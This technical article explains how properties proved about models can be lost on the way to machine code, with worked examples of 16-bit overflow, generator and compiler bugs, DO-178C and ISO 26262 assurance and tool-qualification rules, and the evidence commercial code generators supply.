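# Keeping Proved Properties from Model to Machine Code in Safety-Critical Software

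## From a model to a running program: where a proved property can be lost

Software controls car brakes, aircraft flight surfaces, railway signals and nuclear shutdown systems. Instead of writing this software by hand, engineers often build a model, such as a diagram of blocks and signals or a program in a dataflow language. One tool turns the model into C, and another turns the C into instructions for the processor. Engineers can often prove statements about the model, such as "the output never exceeds 10", because it is compact and has few kinds of parts. A statement proved about the model is called a model-level property, and its proof does not cover the instructions that the processor runs.

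Testing partly guards against this problem. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that tests run the executable, so they can expose errors introduced by the compiler as well as errors in the source. A proof about the model or the source cannot expose compiler errors. The more a project relies on proof instead of tests, the more it needs a separate reason to trust the translation. How strong that reason must be depends on the assurance level, a grade that safety standards base on the consequences of failure.

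### The chain of translations

| Step | Who or what performs it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements to model | Engineers, in a design tool such as Simulink or SCADE | Model |
| Model to source code | A code generator | C files |
| C to machine instructions | A compiler and its assembler | Object code |
| Object code to loadable program | A linker, which adds libraries and start-up code | Executable object code |

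Simulink is a block-diagram environment from MathWorks. SCADE is a commercial tool, common in avionics, that builds on the dataflow language Lustre. The first step depends on human judgement, and no proof about a model can show that the engineers understood what the customer needed. The later steps are mechanical, but each is complex. *Partition Based Differential Testing for Finding Embedded Code Generation Bugs in Simulink* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Simulink generates C. The code generator first writes an intermediate file that describes the model, the target language and the level of optimisation. Another program then combines that file with template files, some for the target system and some for individual blocks, to produce the C code.

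Factory controllers follow the same pattern, which *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) traces for OpenPLC, an open-source system that runs control programs on cheap microcontroller boards. The editor exports the program as an XML file, a compiler called MATIEC turns it into C, and the board's compiler turns the C into object code. The linker then joins this to a runtime that connects the program's input and output addresses to physical pins. Verification tools for such programs work on the XML or its equivalent, which doesn't show the board's integer width or the range of its sensors.

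Engineers use three families of formal methods to prove properties along the chain. In theorem proving, a person or a program derives the property from definitions by logical steps, often in a proof assistant, which checks every step mechanically. In model checking, a tool searches the reachable states of a system for one that violates the property and, if it finds one, returns the run that leads to it. In abstract interpretation, a tool computes a safe overestimate of the values each variable can take, so it misses no violation of the kind it looks for but raises some false alarms. A diagram in Leroy (2011), *Verifying a compiler*, places model checking beside the model, and program proof and static analysis (which includes abstract interpretation) beside the C source. It places nothing beside the executable, and Leroy warns that guarantees obtained at source level "may not carry over".

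### An average that falls outside its inputs

Suppose a model averages two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, both whole numbers. An engineer proves that the average always lies between them. The proof is short: if *a* ≤ *b*, then 2*a* ≤ *a* + *b* ≤ 2*b*, and halving gives a result between *a* and *b*. Rounding to a whole number cannot push it past either end. The code generator emits the obvious C:

`avg = (a + b) / 2;`

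Suppose the program runs on a processor with 16-bit integers, which range from −32,768 to 32,767, and both sensors read 20,000. Their sum is 40,000, which does not fit. The hardware typically keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which here amounts to subtracting 65,536, so the sum becomes −25,536. The program then halves this and reports −12,768 instead of 20,000.

Signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so we can say only what typically happens. Behaviour is undefined when a program uses a non-portable or erroneous construct and the standard places no requirement on the result; Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language* reproduces the formal wording. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, a program that overflows in this way can do anything, including overrun a buffer, and can misbehave even before the overflow. A compiler may assume that the overflow never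 happens and delete a later check whose only purpose was to catch it. Overflow is one of 221 entries in the Undefined Behavior Study Group's *Examples of Undefined Behavior*, a working document for the C standards committee.

The same line of C is safe on a machine with a 32-bit `int`. C converts operands narrower than `int` to `int` before adding them, so two 16-bit readings that sum to 40,000 give the correct average of 20,000. The Arduino Due has a 32-bit `int`, but the Arduino Uno has a 16-bit one, so moving the program from the Due to the Uno loses the property even if the model and the C code stay the same. The popular rewrite `a + (b - a) / 2` can also overflow on the Uno, because readings of −20,000 and 20,000 differ by 40,000. Computing the sum in a wider type reliably prevents the overflow.

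Dantas and colleagues describe a tank alarm that should sound at 80 per cent. The sensor gives readings from 0 to 1,023, and the program multiplies each reading by 100 to scale it to a percentage. With 32-bit integers, their model checker proves that every reading of 819 or more raises the alarm. With 16-bit integers, it finds a counterexample at 898, when the tank is about 88 per cent full. The product, 89,800, is too large for a 16-bit integer and wraps around, so the computed level drops to 23 per cent and the alarm stays off. No reading can set off the alarm with 16-bit integers, because the largest product they can hold, 32,767, scales to only 32 per cent.

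The same researchers checked 123 real control programs and found no genuine 16-bit overflow. Their tool flagged 54 of the programs, but all 54 alarms were false because they depended on sensor values that the hardware cannot produce, such as −32,764. The alarms disappeared once the researchers limited each input to its real range. A faithful check therefore needs both the target's integer width and its true input ranges.

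### What a faithful translation guarantees

To say where the average went wrong, one needs a definition of a correct translation. Leroy starts from the observable behaviours of a program: whether it terminates, runs for ever or "goes wrong" by performing an undefined operation, together with the trace of its inputs and outputs. Write *S* for the source program and *T* for its translation, and call *S* safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. Semantic preservation is then the condition

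*S* is safe ⟹ every behaviour of *T* is also a behaviour of *S*.

The condition applies in only one direction because a language may permit several behaviours and the compiler may choose among them. It also does not cover execution time, so it does not support a proof that a control step finishes within five milliseconds.

Property preservation concerns a single specification. It holds if, whenever *S* is safe and all its behaviours meet the specification, the same is true of *T*. Semantic preservation implies property preservation for every specification about observable behaviour, because each behaviour of *T* is one that *S* could have shown, and all of those met the specification. Preserving one property does not imply semantic preservation. For example, a translator that swapped a red lamp for a green one would still preserve "the output never exceeds 10".

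Both conditions compose across translation steps. If the step from model to C preserves semantics and the step from C to object code does too, then so does the whole translation, provided both steps are based on the same semantics for C. This requirement is easy to miss when the code generator and the compiler come from different suppliers.

Under this definition, the compiler did not cause the error in the average. On a 16-bit machine the C program is not safe for inputs of 20,000, and semantic preservation requires nothing of the translation of an unsafe program. The error is in the code generator only if the model's addition means addition of unbounded whole numbers. If it means 16-bit addition that wraps, the C must still avoid undefined behaviour, but the larger mistake is in the proof, which assumed arithmetic that the model did not have. Even with a perfect compiler, someone must therefore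 also prove that the source is free of undefined behaviour, using the target machine's integer sizes.

### Seven ways to lose a property

Number formats can undermine a proof before any code exists. In Simulink, multiplying 127 by 2 in 8-bit integers gives −2, or 127 if the engineer has selected a setting that clamps results to the largest value. Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026) note in *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* that verification tools from other suppliers often replace such arithmetic with idealised mathematics. MathWorks' own prover, Simulink Design Verifier, may also convert floating-point numbers to exact fractions, which ignores rounding and the limits of the number range, according to MathWorks' *Approximations During Model Analysis*. Averaging two values near the top of the floating-point range gives infinity because their sum overflows, as in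 the 16-bit example. Ishii and colleagues ran 2,168 single-block tests on the R2025b release and found 101 in which the prover accepted a property that failed in a run reaching infinity. They deliberately included extreme inputs, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary models, but an engineer cannot assume that a "valid" result covers runs that reach infinity.

The order of evaluation matters because floating-point operations round, so algebraically equal expressions can give different results. In *Ensuring Numerical Reproducibility for Model-Based Software Engineering*, a study for the European Space Agency, Arregi, Schriever and colleagues (2019) compared ways of computing one polynomial of degree 12. Separate multiplications and additions gave 40,037.525, while an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding gave 40,037.488. The accurate value is 40,037.495. A limit proved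 for one sequence of operations may therefore fail by a small margin for another. Integer code can also depend on evaluation order. C lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression, so if two function calls in an expression change the same variable, the result can depend on which call runs first.

A third source of error is state. In the model, the blocks of a diagram act together at each time step, but C statements run one after another. A delay block outputs the value from the previous step, so the generated code must read the old value before it stores the new one. If it stores too early, a property that links consecutive steps, such as "the command changes by at most 2 per step", can fail even though every formula is right. MathWorks' *R2015aSP1 Update 3 Release Notes* record incorrect reuse of a variable next to a delay block. MathWorks is still fixing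 errors with delay blocks, and its *Bug Fixes in R2026b Prerelease* includes cases where partly specified initial values could yield incorrect code.

Library blocks bring in code that the modeller never sees. Jiang and colleagues found that the generator replaced a Simulink sine block with the sine function of the standard C library. The two agree on ordinary inputs but differ on inputs around 10 to the power 17. The R2026b list also contains a wrong replacement library for the arctangent function on one family of Texas Instruments chips. Arregi and colleagues prevented such differences in a deliberately chaotic test model by using a single mathematical library in the simulation, in the generated code on a PC and on the target processor, and by controlling compiler and processor settings. The results were identical to the last bit over 482,070 iterations, though they do not claim that their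 guidelines work for every program.

Code generators also have bugs. Jiang and colleagues took random Simulink models of 100 blocks and grouped some of the blocks into a subsystem, a change that should affect only the layout of the code. They generated C from both versions and compared the outputs. In two weeks they found 11 bugs that MathWorks engineers confirmed in the R2022a release, including a minus-sign block that lost data inside nested subsystems. These results show that ordinary blocks can trigger bugs, but random models differ from the ones engineers draw, so the count does not measure how often a production design would meet one. MathWorks warns customers that generated code might contain bugs, "some of which are not detected by a compiler". Smaller generators have bugs too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a checker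 for Copilot, a language for programs that monitor other systems. The paper reports problems that include incorrect C and mismatches between the meanings of Copilot and C.

Compilers add faults of their own. GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compiler systems, still have correctness bugs after decades of work, according to *SimP* (2026), a paper on shrinking the programs that expose them. A common symptom is a program that runs normally at one optimisation level and crashes at another. Leroy writes that the traditional defence is to switch off all optimisation and review the assembly code by hand, which takes time, slows the program and still does not fully solve the problem.

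Linking can introduce errors even when each file is correct on its own. A linker matches names across separately compiled files and generally does not check that the C types agree. If one file declares a shared variable as a 16-bit integer and another defines it with 32 bits, the program may link without an error message, but its behaviour is undefined. On a controller board, the final assembly also maps program addresses to pins. Dantas and colleagues describe outputs assigned to the wrong pin and two addresses assigned to the same pin. Such a mistake can make the alarm logic drive the wrong pin even though the logic is correct in the model, the C and the object code.

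### Four responses

Engineers can test the output by running the compiled program on the target or a simulator and comparing its results with the requirements and the model. They can check each translation with a tool that compares the output with the input, which is called translation validation. They can attach a certificate to the program, a proof of stated properties that an independent checker can verify without trusting the translator. Or they can prove once that the translator is correct for every program it accepts, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did. *Closing the Gap* (Schommer, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2017) summarises that work.

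## What aircraft and car rules demand at each assurance level

Before designing software, aircraft and car engineers grade the harm it could do. The grade determines which steps from model to machine code they must check and how thoroughly. Both industries' rules center on reviews and tests, and neither set requires a proof that the machine code matches the model, even at the strictest grade.

### From a hazard to a Design Assurance Level

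An aircraft project starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list each function, work out how it could stop or malfunction, and rate the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The ratings come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They run from "no safety effect" through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic, which means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

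Aircraft software gets its Design Assurance Level (DAL) from the worst failure it could cause. A thrust reverser, for example, turns an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. If it stays shut on the runway, the pilots still have wheel brakes, but if it opens in flight, they may lose control. Engineers rate the in-flight failure as catastrophic, so the software that commands the reverser is level A. Independent safeguards can reduce the level. Under ARP4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, two independent systems can each be level B if both would have to go wrong to cause the failure.

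Engineers can support a hardware design with failure rates. The FAA's guideline for a catastrophic failure condition is about one occurrence in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause one. Nobody could show that software meets this guideline by flying it, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Software also doesn't wear out. If it contains a mistake, the mistake takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive.

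Trying every input works only for very simple programs. At 1,000 tests a second, it takes 50 days to try every combination of two 16-bit inputs and almost 9,000 years to try every combination of three, even if the program stores nothing from earlier steps. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work throughout the project to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work must be.

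### From 26 objectives to 71

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, turns that principle into a list of objectives for each level. RTCA, a US industry body, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists it as the current version, published in 2011.

FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. An applicant who chooses this way must meet every objective for the assigned level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has harmonised its guidance with the FAA's as far as practicable, according to its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, so European applicants face nearly the same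 terms.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) summarises how the number of objectives and the required code coverage increase with the assurance level. The table below adds the FAA's probability guidelines and the number of objectives that need independence, meaning someone other than the author must do the checking.

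| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Probability guideline per flight hour | Objectives | With independence | Code coverage by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ or less | 26 | 2 | None |
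| E | No safety effect | No limit | 0 | 0 | None |

At level D, engineers test the executable object code against the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They don't have to review the source code. Level C adds 36 objectives, by far the largest step, and most of them concern the design and the code. Engineers must check the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly, then review the source code against them and test the program against both sets of requirements.

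Level B adds seven objectives, which are decision coverage and six checks that the requirements, architecture and source code suit the target computer or can be verified. Level A adds only two more, MC/DC and the verification of object code that engineers cannot trace to the source code. Level A also requires independence for 30 objectives, up from 18 at Level B, so much of the extra cost comes from having other people repeat or review the work.

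### What coverage can and cannot show

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test has reached. Unreached code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

Suppose the reverser may open only on the ground, and then only if the pilot pulls a lever or a mechanic sends a service command. The C code is:

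`if (ground && (lever || service)) open_reverser();`

The whole expression in the outer brackets is a decision, and `ground`, `lever` and `service` are its conditions. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which the decision comes out both true and false, each condition takes both values, and each condition is shown to affect the outcome on its own. The usual way to show this is a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. MC/DC also requires the tests to use every entry to and exit from the program. Four tests are enough for this decision:

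| Test | ground | lever | service | Reverser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | opens |
| 2 | false | true | false | stays shut |
| 3 | true | false | false | stays shut |
| 4 | true | false | true | opens |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate `ground`, tests 1 and 3 isolate `lever`, and tests 3 and 4 isolate `service`. Level C needs only test 1, because it reaches every statement. Level B needs tests 1 and 2, because they take the decision both ways. MC/DC can catch mistakes that those two tests miss. For example, if a code generator left out `service`, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 4 would fail.

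MC/DC does not catch every error. Suppose the code generator omits the inner brackets and writes `ground && lever || service`. C groups the "and" first, so a service command opens the reverser even in flight. All four tests still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The program therefore violates the property that the reverser never opens in flight, even if an engineer proved it on the model. A careful tester would use the requirement to add a test with a service command in flight, but full MC/DC can be achieved without one.

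Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, also distinguishes test results, which give evidence of correctness, from the coverage figure, which does not. Generated code can make full coverage impossible. LDRA's *Testing auto-generated code for safety-critical systems* shows a report on generated code with an `if` statement whose condition is always true. No test can take the false branch, so the team must remove or explain that branch. LDRA also sells test tools, but anyone can easily confirm that such a branch is unreachable.

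### Object code that no source line explains

A compiler sometimes adds instructions that the programmer didn't write, such as a check that an array index is within bounds or a call to a support library. Tests may satisfy MC/DC on the source code without ever exercising these instructions. At level A, engineers must therefore identify any added code that they cannot trace directly to source statements and show that it is correct.

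Rapita Systems describes two ways to look for such code, both taken from DO-248C, the companion document that explains DO-178C. In the first, the team studies the compiler by writing small programs that use every construct its coding standard allows, including nested ones, compiling them with the project's exact settings, and reading the object code. This takes a lot of work, but later projects can reuse the result if they keep the same compiler, settings and coding standard. In the second, the team examines the product's own object code. This takes less work the first time, but the team must repeat it whenever the source or settings change, and it may find added code late in the project. Some teams check the riskiest constructs early and examine the product afterwards.

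Neither DO-178C nor DO-248C gives a specific method for verifying the added code once a team has found it. Rapita Systems suggests writing requirements for the code, then testing or analysing it against them.

Engineers can also measure coverage on the object code, but covering every branch instruction is not always equivalent to MC/DC. For a decision of the form `(a && b) || c`, three tests can take every branch both ways, while MC/DC needs at least four. EASA's proposed memorandum *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), which dates from the time of the previous standard, DO-178B, has a section on when object code coverage may count as equivalent.

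This duty concerns only code that the compiler added, so it is narrower than a check that the compiler preserved the program's meaning. Instructions that trace to a source line can still compute the wrong value, and a level A project relies mainly on tests of the executable object code to catch such errors. Optimisation makes tracing harder because it moves, merges and deletes instructions, which is one reason why, as LDRA reports, safety-critical developers typically avoid it. One drawback of avoiding it is the slower code that Leroy describes.

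### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification only if a project uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate an activity required by DO-178C and nobody verifies its output. The detailed rules are in DO-330, which the aviation committee wrote as a separate document so that other industries could adopt it. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains how a project determines which of DO-330's five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies to a tool.

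A tool's qualification level depends on the DAL of the software and on which of three criteria fits the tool's use. Criterion 1 covers tools that could put an error into the airborne software, such as code generators. Criterion 3 covers tools that could only fail to detect an error, such as coding-standard checkers. Criterion 2 covers tools that could also only miss an error, but whose results the project uses to drop some other activity. For example, an analyser might prove that a program contains no overflow. If the team uses this result only in its source code review, criterion 3 applies. If the team also cancels its overflow tests, criterion 2 applies, because those tests might have caught an overflow that the analyser missed.

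| DAL | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest level. TQL-5 requires no data from the tool's developer. The user writes down what the tool must do, then shows that it does so in the environment where the project runs it. TQL-4 also requires the developer to describe every function of the tool and verify the tool against that description. A tool is qualified only for a particular use on a particular project, so a supplier can sell a tool with evidence to support qualification, but not one that is already qualified for every project.

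Under these rules, an unchecked code generator at level A needs TQL-1. At this level, someone other than the programmer must review hand-written C. If the project skips that review because a tool wrote the code, it has to rely on the tool being correct, and a mistake in the tool could enter every program it generates. The rules therefore require about as much rigour for the code generator as for the flight software.

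That is expensive, because a code generator can be much larger than the software it produces. In *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator* (2016), Taft, Richa and Toom roughly estimated the traditional cost at hundreds of hours per thousand lines of tool code, or about five million dollars for a tool of 100,000 lines. They were working on a cheaper method of their own at the time.

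A project can avoid qualifying its code generator at TQL-1 by checking the generated code. If it reviews and tests the generated C as if a person had written it, the generator needs no qualification. It can also run a separate tool that compares each output with its model. This checker cannot insert errors, so Taft and colleagues place it at TQL-4 even for level A software. According to Pothon, the lower level applies only if the project shows that the checker covers all the objectives it replaces, that the unqualified generator cannot interfere with it, and that no single mistake could affect both. For example, a bug in a shared library might make both tools fail in the same way.

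Qualifying a code generator also leaves the project with verification work to do. The generator translates a model without verifying it, so a wrong model gives wrong code. With a qualified generator, the project can claim most of the objectives for reviewing source code: that the code follows the low-level requirements and the architecture, traces to them, obeys the coding standard, and is accurate and consistent. The project must still analyse worst-case execution time and stack use after generation, and confirm that it ran the tool on every input file.

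The tests are harder to drop. DO-330 describes three scenarios for showing that the executable object code meets the low-level requirements. Engineers write tests from the model in the first scenario, and from the requirements above the model in the second. In the third, they rely on tool qualification and on verifying a representative set of models, so they do most of the work once instead of for each software version. A project using the third scenario must show that this one-off work is equivalent to the tests it would otherwise have run.

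Compilers usually do not need to be qualified because the tests run on their output. DO-178C treats a compiler as acceptable for a product once that product has been successfully verified. So a level A project may use an unqualified compiler alongside a code generator whose qualification file cost millions of dollars.

### When the model is the requirement

In a conventional project, engineers write the low-level requirements in words and programmers turn them into code, but model-based projects can express those requirements as a model. An FAA circular directs such projects to DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. It also recognises supplements on object-oriented software and formal methods, but none on machine learning.

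DO-331 distinguishes specification models from design models. A specification model states high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. A design model defines the software's internal structure and calculations, and takes the place of low-level requirements. One model cannot serve as both. A model used for code generation is normally a design model, and engineers must have higher-level requirements to check it against. Without them, tests could show that the code agrees with the model but not that the model is right.

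A design model that limits the command to an actuator might contain a block that clips its input to meet the higher-level requirement "the command shall never exceed 10". The developers must follow a written modelling standard, which could forbid blocks with ambiguous behaviour. They must also measure model coverage, which shows whether the checks based on the higher-level requirements have exercised every part of the model. In this example, the checks would need to include an input above the limit and one below it. A part that no check reaches may implement a function that nobody requested.

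Engineers may use simulation to satisfy some of the review and analysis objectives for the model. The FAA asks applicants to list those objectives and justify in detail how simulation, alone or with reviews, fully satisfies each one. All other objectives still need reviews and analyses.

A proof that the output never exceeds 10 can strengthen the case for the model, and DO-333, the formal methods supplement, governs the credit a project may claim for it. But the proof and the simulation cover only the model, so under DO-331 the project must still verify the C and the object code.

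### Cars add exposure and control to severity

Car makers use ISO 26262, a functional safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest, unlike in aviation, where A is the strictest. Hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

To assign an ASIL, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure, from E1 to E4, rates how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C1 to C3, rates how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm. The standard combines the ratings in a table that is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

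Suppose electric power steering turns the wheels hard at motorway speed without any driver input. People could die (S3), drivers often travel at such speeds (E4), and few could correct the car in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If the same failure were dangerous only in a situation that takes up less than 1 per cent of driving time (E2), the total would be 8 and the hazard would be ASIL B.

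An aircraft rating starts from the severity of the outcome, whereas a car failure that could kill the occupants may receive any grade from quality management to ASIL D. So although ASIL D and DAL A are the strictest grades in their industries, they are not equivalent, and evidence that satisfies one does not automatically satisfy the other.

ISO 26262 also covers the risks of translation. LDRA quotes its warning that model-based development "may also introduce issues causing systematic faults", and says the standard requires evidence that source code complies with its design, including when the design is a model.

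### Tool confidence levels: a worked example

A car project classifies each software tool by two questions. Tool impact asks whether a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If not, the answer is TI1; otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection asks how confident the team is that it would prevent or catch a wrong output. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2 and anything lower is TD3. Together the answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

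| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium | TD3: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible impact | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible impact | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbering can mislead anyone who knows aviation. TCL1 is the easiest level and needs no qualification, while TQL-1 is the hardest.

For example, a steering controller at ASIL D might contain a limiter that must keep the torque command at or below 10. The code generator could emit C that drops the limit, so its impact is TI2. After every generation, the team could run the model and the compiled code on the same inputs, including values just below, at and just above the limit, measure code coverage, and investigate every difference. If the team can argue that these steps would very probably expose a wrong output, detection is TD1 and the tool is TCL1, so it needs no qualification even though it writes code for an ASIL D function.

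Suppose instead that the team trusts the code generator and tests only the finished steering system. A missing limit might never show up in those tests, so detection is TD3 and the same tool becomes TCL3. At ASIL D the standard then highly recommends qualifying the tool by validating it with tests or by using one that its supplier developed under a safety standard. It also recommends, less strongly, relying on a record of successful use or on an assessment of how the supplier develops the tool.

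The classification therefore depends mostly on a judgement about the team's own tests, which a team under pressure has reason to overrate. For example, a comparison over ordinary angles would have missed the sine-block error that Jiang and colleagues found at very large inputs. A TD1 claim is safest when it lists the errors the code generator could make and the step that would catch each one.

### Back-to-back testing and the place of proof

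The comparison in that example is called back-to-back testing. Engineers feed the same inputs to the model and to the code generated from it, then compare the outputs at each step, allowing for small rounding differences. The model supplies the expected results, so a computer can run thousands of cases without anyone working out the answers by hand.

In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the code on an ordinary computer, while in processor-in-the-loop testing they run it on the target processor or a close equivalent. If averaging two sensor readings causes an overflow on a 16-bit controller, the code would still pass a software-in-the-loop test on a 32-bit desktop computer, and only the test on the target would expose the error. ISO 26262 allows teams to test software units away from the target, but they must then analyse how the code and environment differ from those on the target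 and plan further tests on the target to cover the differences.

Back-to-back tests also share any mistake in the model. If the modeller set the limit to 100 instead of 10, the model and the code agree perfectly. For this reason the standard lists such tests alongside tests written from the requirements, and not in place of them. These are its recommendations for verifying a software unit:

| Method or coverage measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
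|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis by abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means the standard makes no recommendation for or against the method. Formal verification is at most "recommended", even at ASIL D. A team may leave it out and still conform if it can justify the set of methods it chose. The standard also rates a proof about the object code no higher than one about the source code.

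The status of MC/DC differs slightly between aircraft and cars. At DAL A it is an objective, so an applicant who follows DO-178C must achieve it or persuade the regulator to accept an alternative. At ASIL D it is highly recommended, and a team that uses another measure must justify the choice.

### The next edition of ISO 26262

The second edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. ISO reviewed and confirmed its software part, ISO 26262-6 (ISO, 2018), in 2024. Committees are now writing a third edition. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, which covers hardware, with voting running into January 2027.

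Part 6 is the most relevant to code generation. Work on its new version began in October 2024, according to *ISO/WD 26262-6*, an entry from DIN, the German standards institute. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would not appear until 2027, and the October ballot is consistent with that.

Teams starting a project now should plan around the 2018 tables, because the draft of Part 5 exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears. Later changes to those systems are covered, however.

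### One limiter in an aircraft and in a car

In this example, two teams generate code from the same limiter model, whose output must never exceed 10. One team uses it to command an aircraft's elevator at DAL A, and the other to control a car's power steering at ASIL D. Both have proved the limit on the model, but neither claims credit for the proof. The table lists the evidence each team needs for each link and whether tests alone could supply it. The list would be different for nuclear software under IEC 60880.

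| Link | Aircraft, DAL A | Do tests suffice? | Car, ASIL D | Do tests suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to model | Independent review and analysis of the model, simulation where justified, and model coverage | No | Verification of the model against the safety requirements, for example by inspection and simulation | No: reviews or analysis belong in the set of methods |
| Model to C | Source code review, or a code generator at TQL-1, or a qualified checker | No | Back-to-back tests, static analysis and a tool confidence level for the code generator | Not normally: static analysis is also highly recommended, though tests can support a TCL1 rating |
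| C to object code | Tests of the executable object code with MC/DC on the source, plus a search for code that does not trace to the source | No: engineers must analyse the object code to find added instructions | Tests on the target, or tests elsewhere plus an analysis of the differences, and a tool confidence level for the compiler | Often, if the tests run on the target and catch compiler errors |
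| Object code to executable | Tests on the target, a check of how the components interact, and a review of the linking data and memory map | No | Integration tests and tests of the complete software on the target hardware | Largely, with analysis of timing, memory use and data flow |

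## Why industrial code generators emit no machine-checkable proof

Companies that sell code generators supply the evidence that aviation and automotive rules require, and those rules do not require proof. The product documents for four commercial generators (Embedded Coder, TargetLink, SCADE KCG and QGen) describe test suites, traceability reports, audits and qualification packages. None describes an independently checkable proof that the generated code behaves as the model does.

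### What the four makers deliver

MathWorks sells Embedded Coder, which turns Simulink models into C or C++, and a certification kit for using it in cars, railways and industrial equipment. According to MathWorks' *Qualification of Embedded Coder and AUTOSAR Blockset for Use in Processes*, the kit contains recommended workflows, ways to catch the tool's errors, test suites, and a function that builds tables linking each part of the model to the code and back. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has certified Embedded Coder for ASIL A to D. That certification depends on a verification workflow that MathWorks says supports back-to-back tests on the target processor, so the customer still has to check each program.

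MathWorks offers a separate checker for aircraft software. MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector* describes how the tool builds its own representation of the model in memory, independently of the code generator, and compares it with the generated code. Some checks are simple, such as whether the code contains functions to initialise the program and run one step. Others examine whether the order of operations respects the data flow between blocks, according to MathWorks (2025). The inspector accepts only a restricted subset of Simulink, as MathWorks' *Using Qualified Tools in a DO-178C Development Process* explains. MathWorks announced in *Simulink Code Inspector and Polyspace Qualified under DO-330* (2015) that the inspector and its static analyser, Polyspace, had reached TQL-4 in an audit with Transport Canada, but it claimed no level for Embedded Coder itself.

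TargetLink, from the German company dSPACE, also generates C from Simulink models. TÜV SÜD recertifies it every year for use up to ASIL D. According to dSPACE's *More Information about TargetLink*, the assessors examined how dSPACE develops and changes the tool, how it handles reported problems, and whether the tool is fit for safety-related work. For aircraft projects, dSPACE supplies a document of about 60 pages on meeting the DO-178C objectives with TargetLink and other companies' tools.

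SCADE KCG generates C or Ada from Scade, a language with roots in Lustre. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2025) describes a certification kit with all the evidence needed to qualify the generator at TQL-1, the strictest level. Ansys (2022) also lists approvals for ASIL D and for the highest integrity levels in railway software. The product range includes a proof tool, Design Verifier, but Ansys presents it as a way to check safety requirements early in development, and its proofs are about the model.

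AdaCore's QGen accepts 120 kinds of Simulink block and generates C or SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal proof. AdaCore's *QGen Toolset Presentation* describes the generator as "being qualified" at TQL-1. Taft and colleagues reported in 2016 that qualification was under way, and a 2021 AdaCore press release on Business Wire also used the phrase "being qualified". Customers who generate SPARK can prove properties of the code directly, but AdaCore does not list a proof that links the code to the model.

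The limiter from the previous section, whose output must never exceed 10, shows how these kinds of evidence differ from a proof.

| Evidence | What it establishes about the limiter | What its reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability report | Which lines of C come from the limiter block | That those lines compute the right value |
| Test suite | The output stays at or below 10 in every case tried | That the code treats all other inputs correctly |
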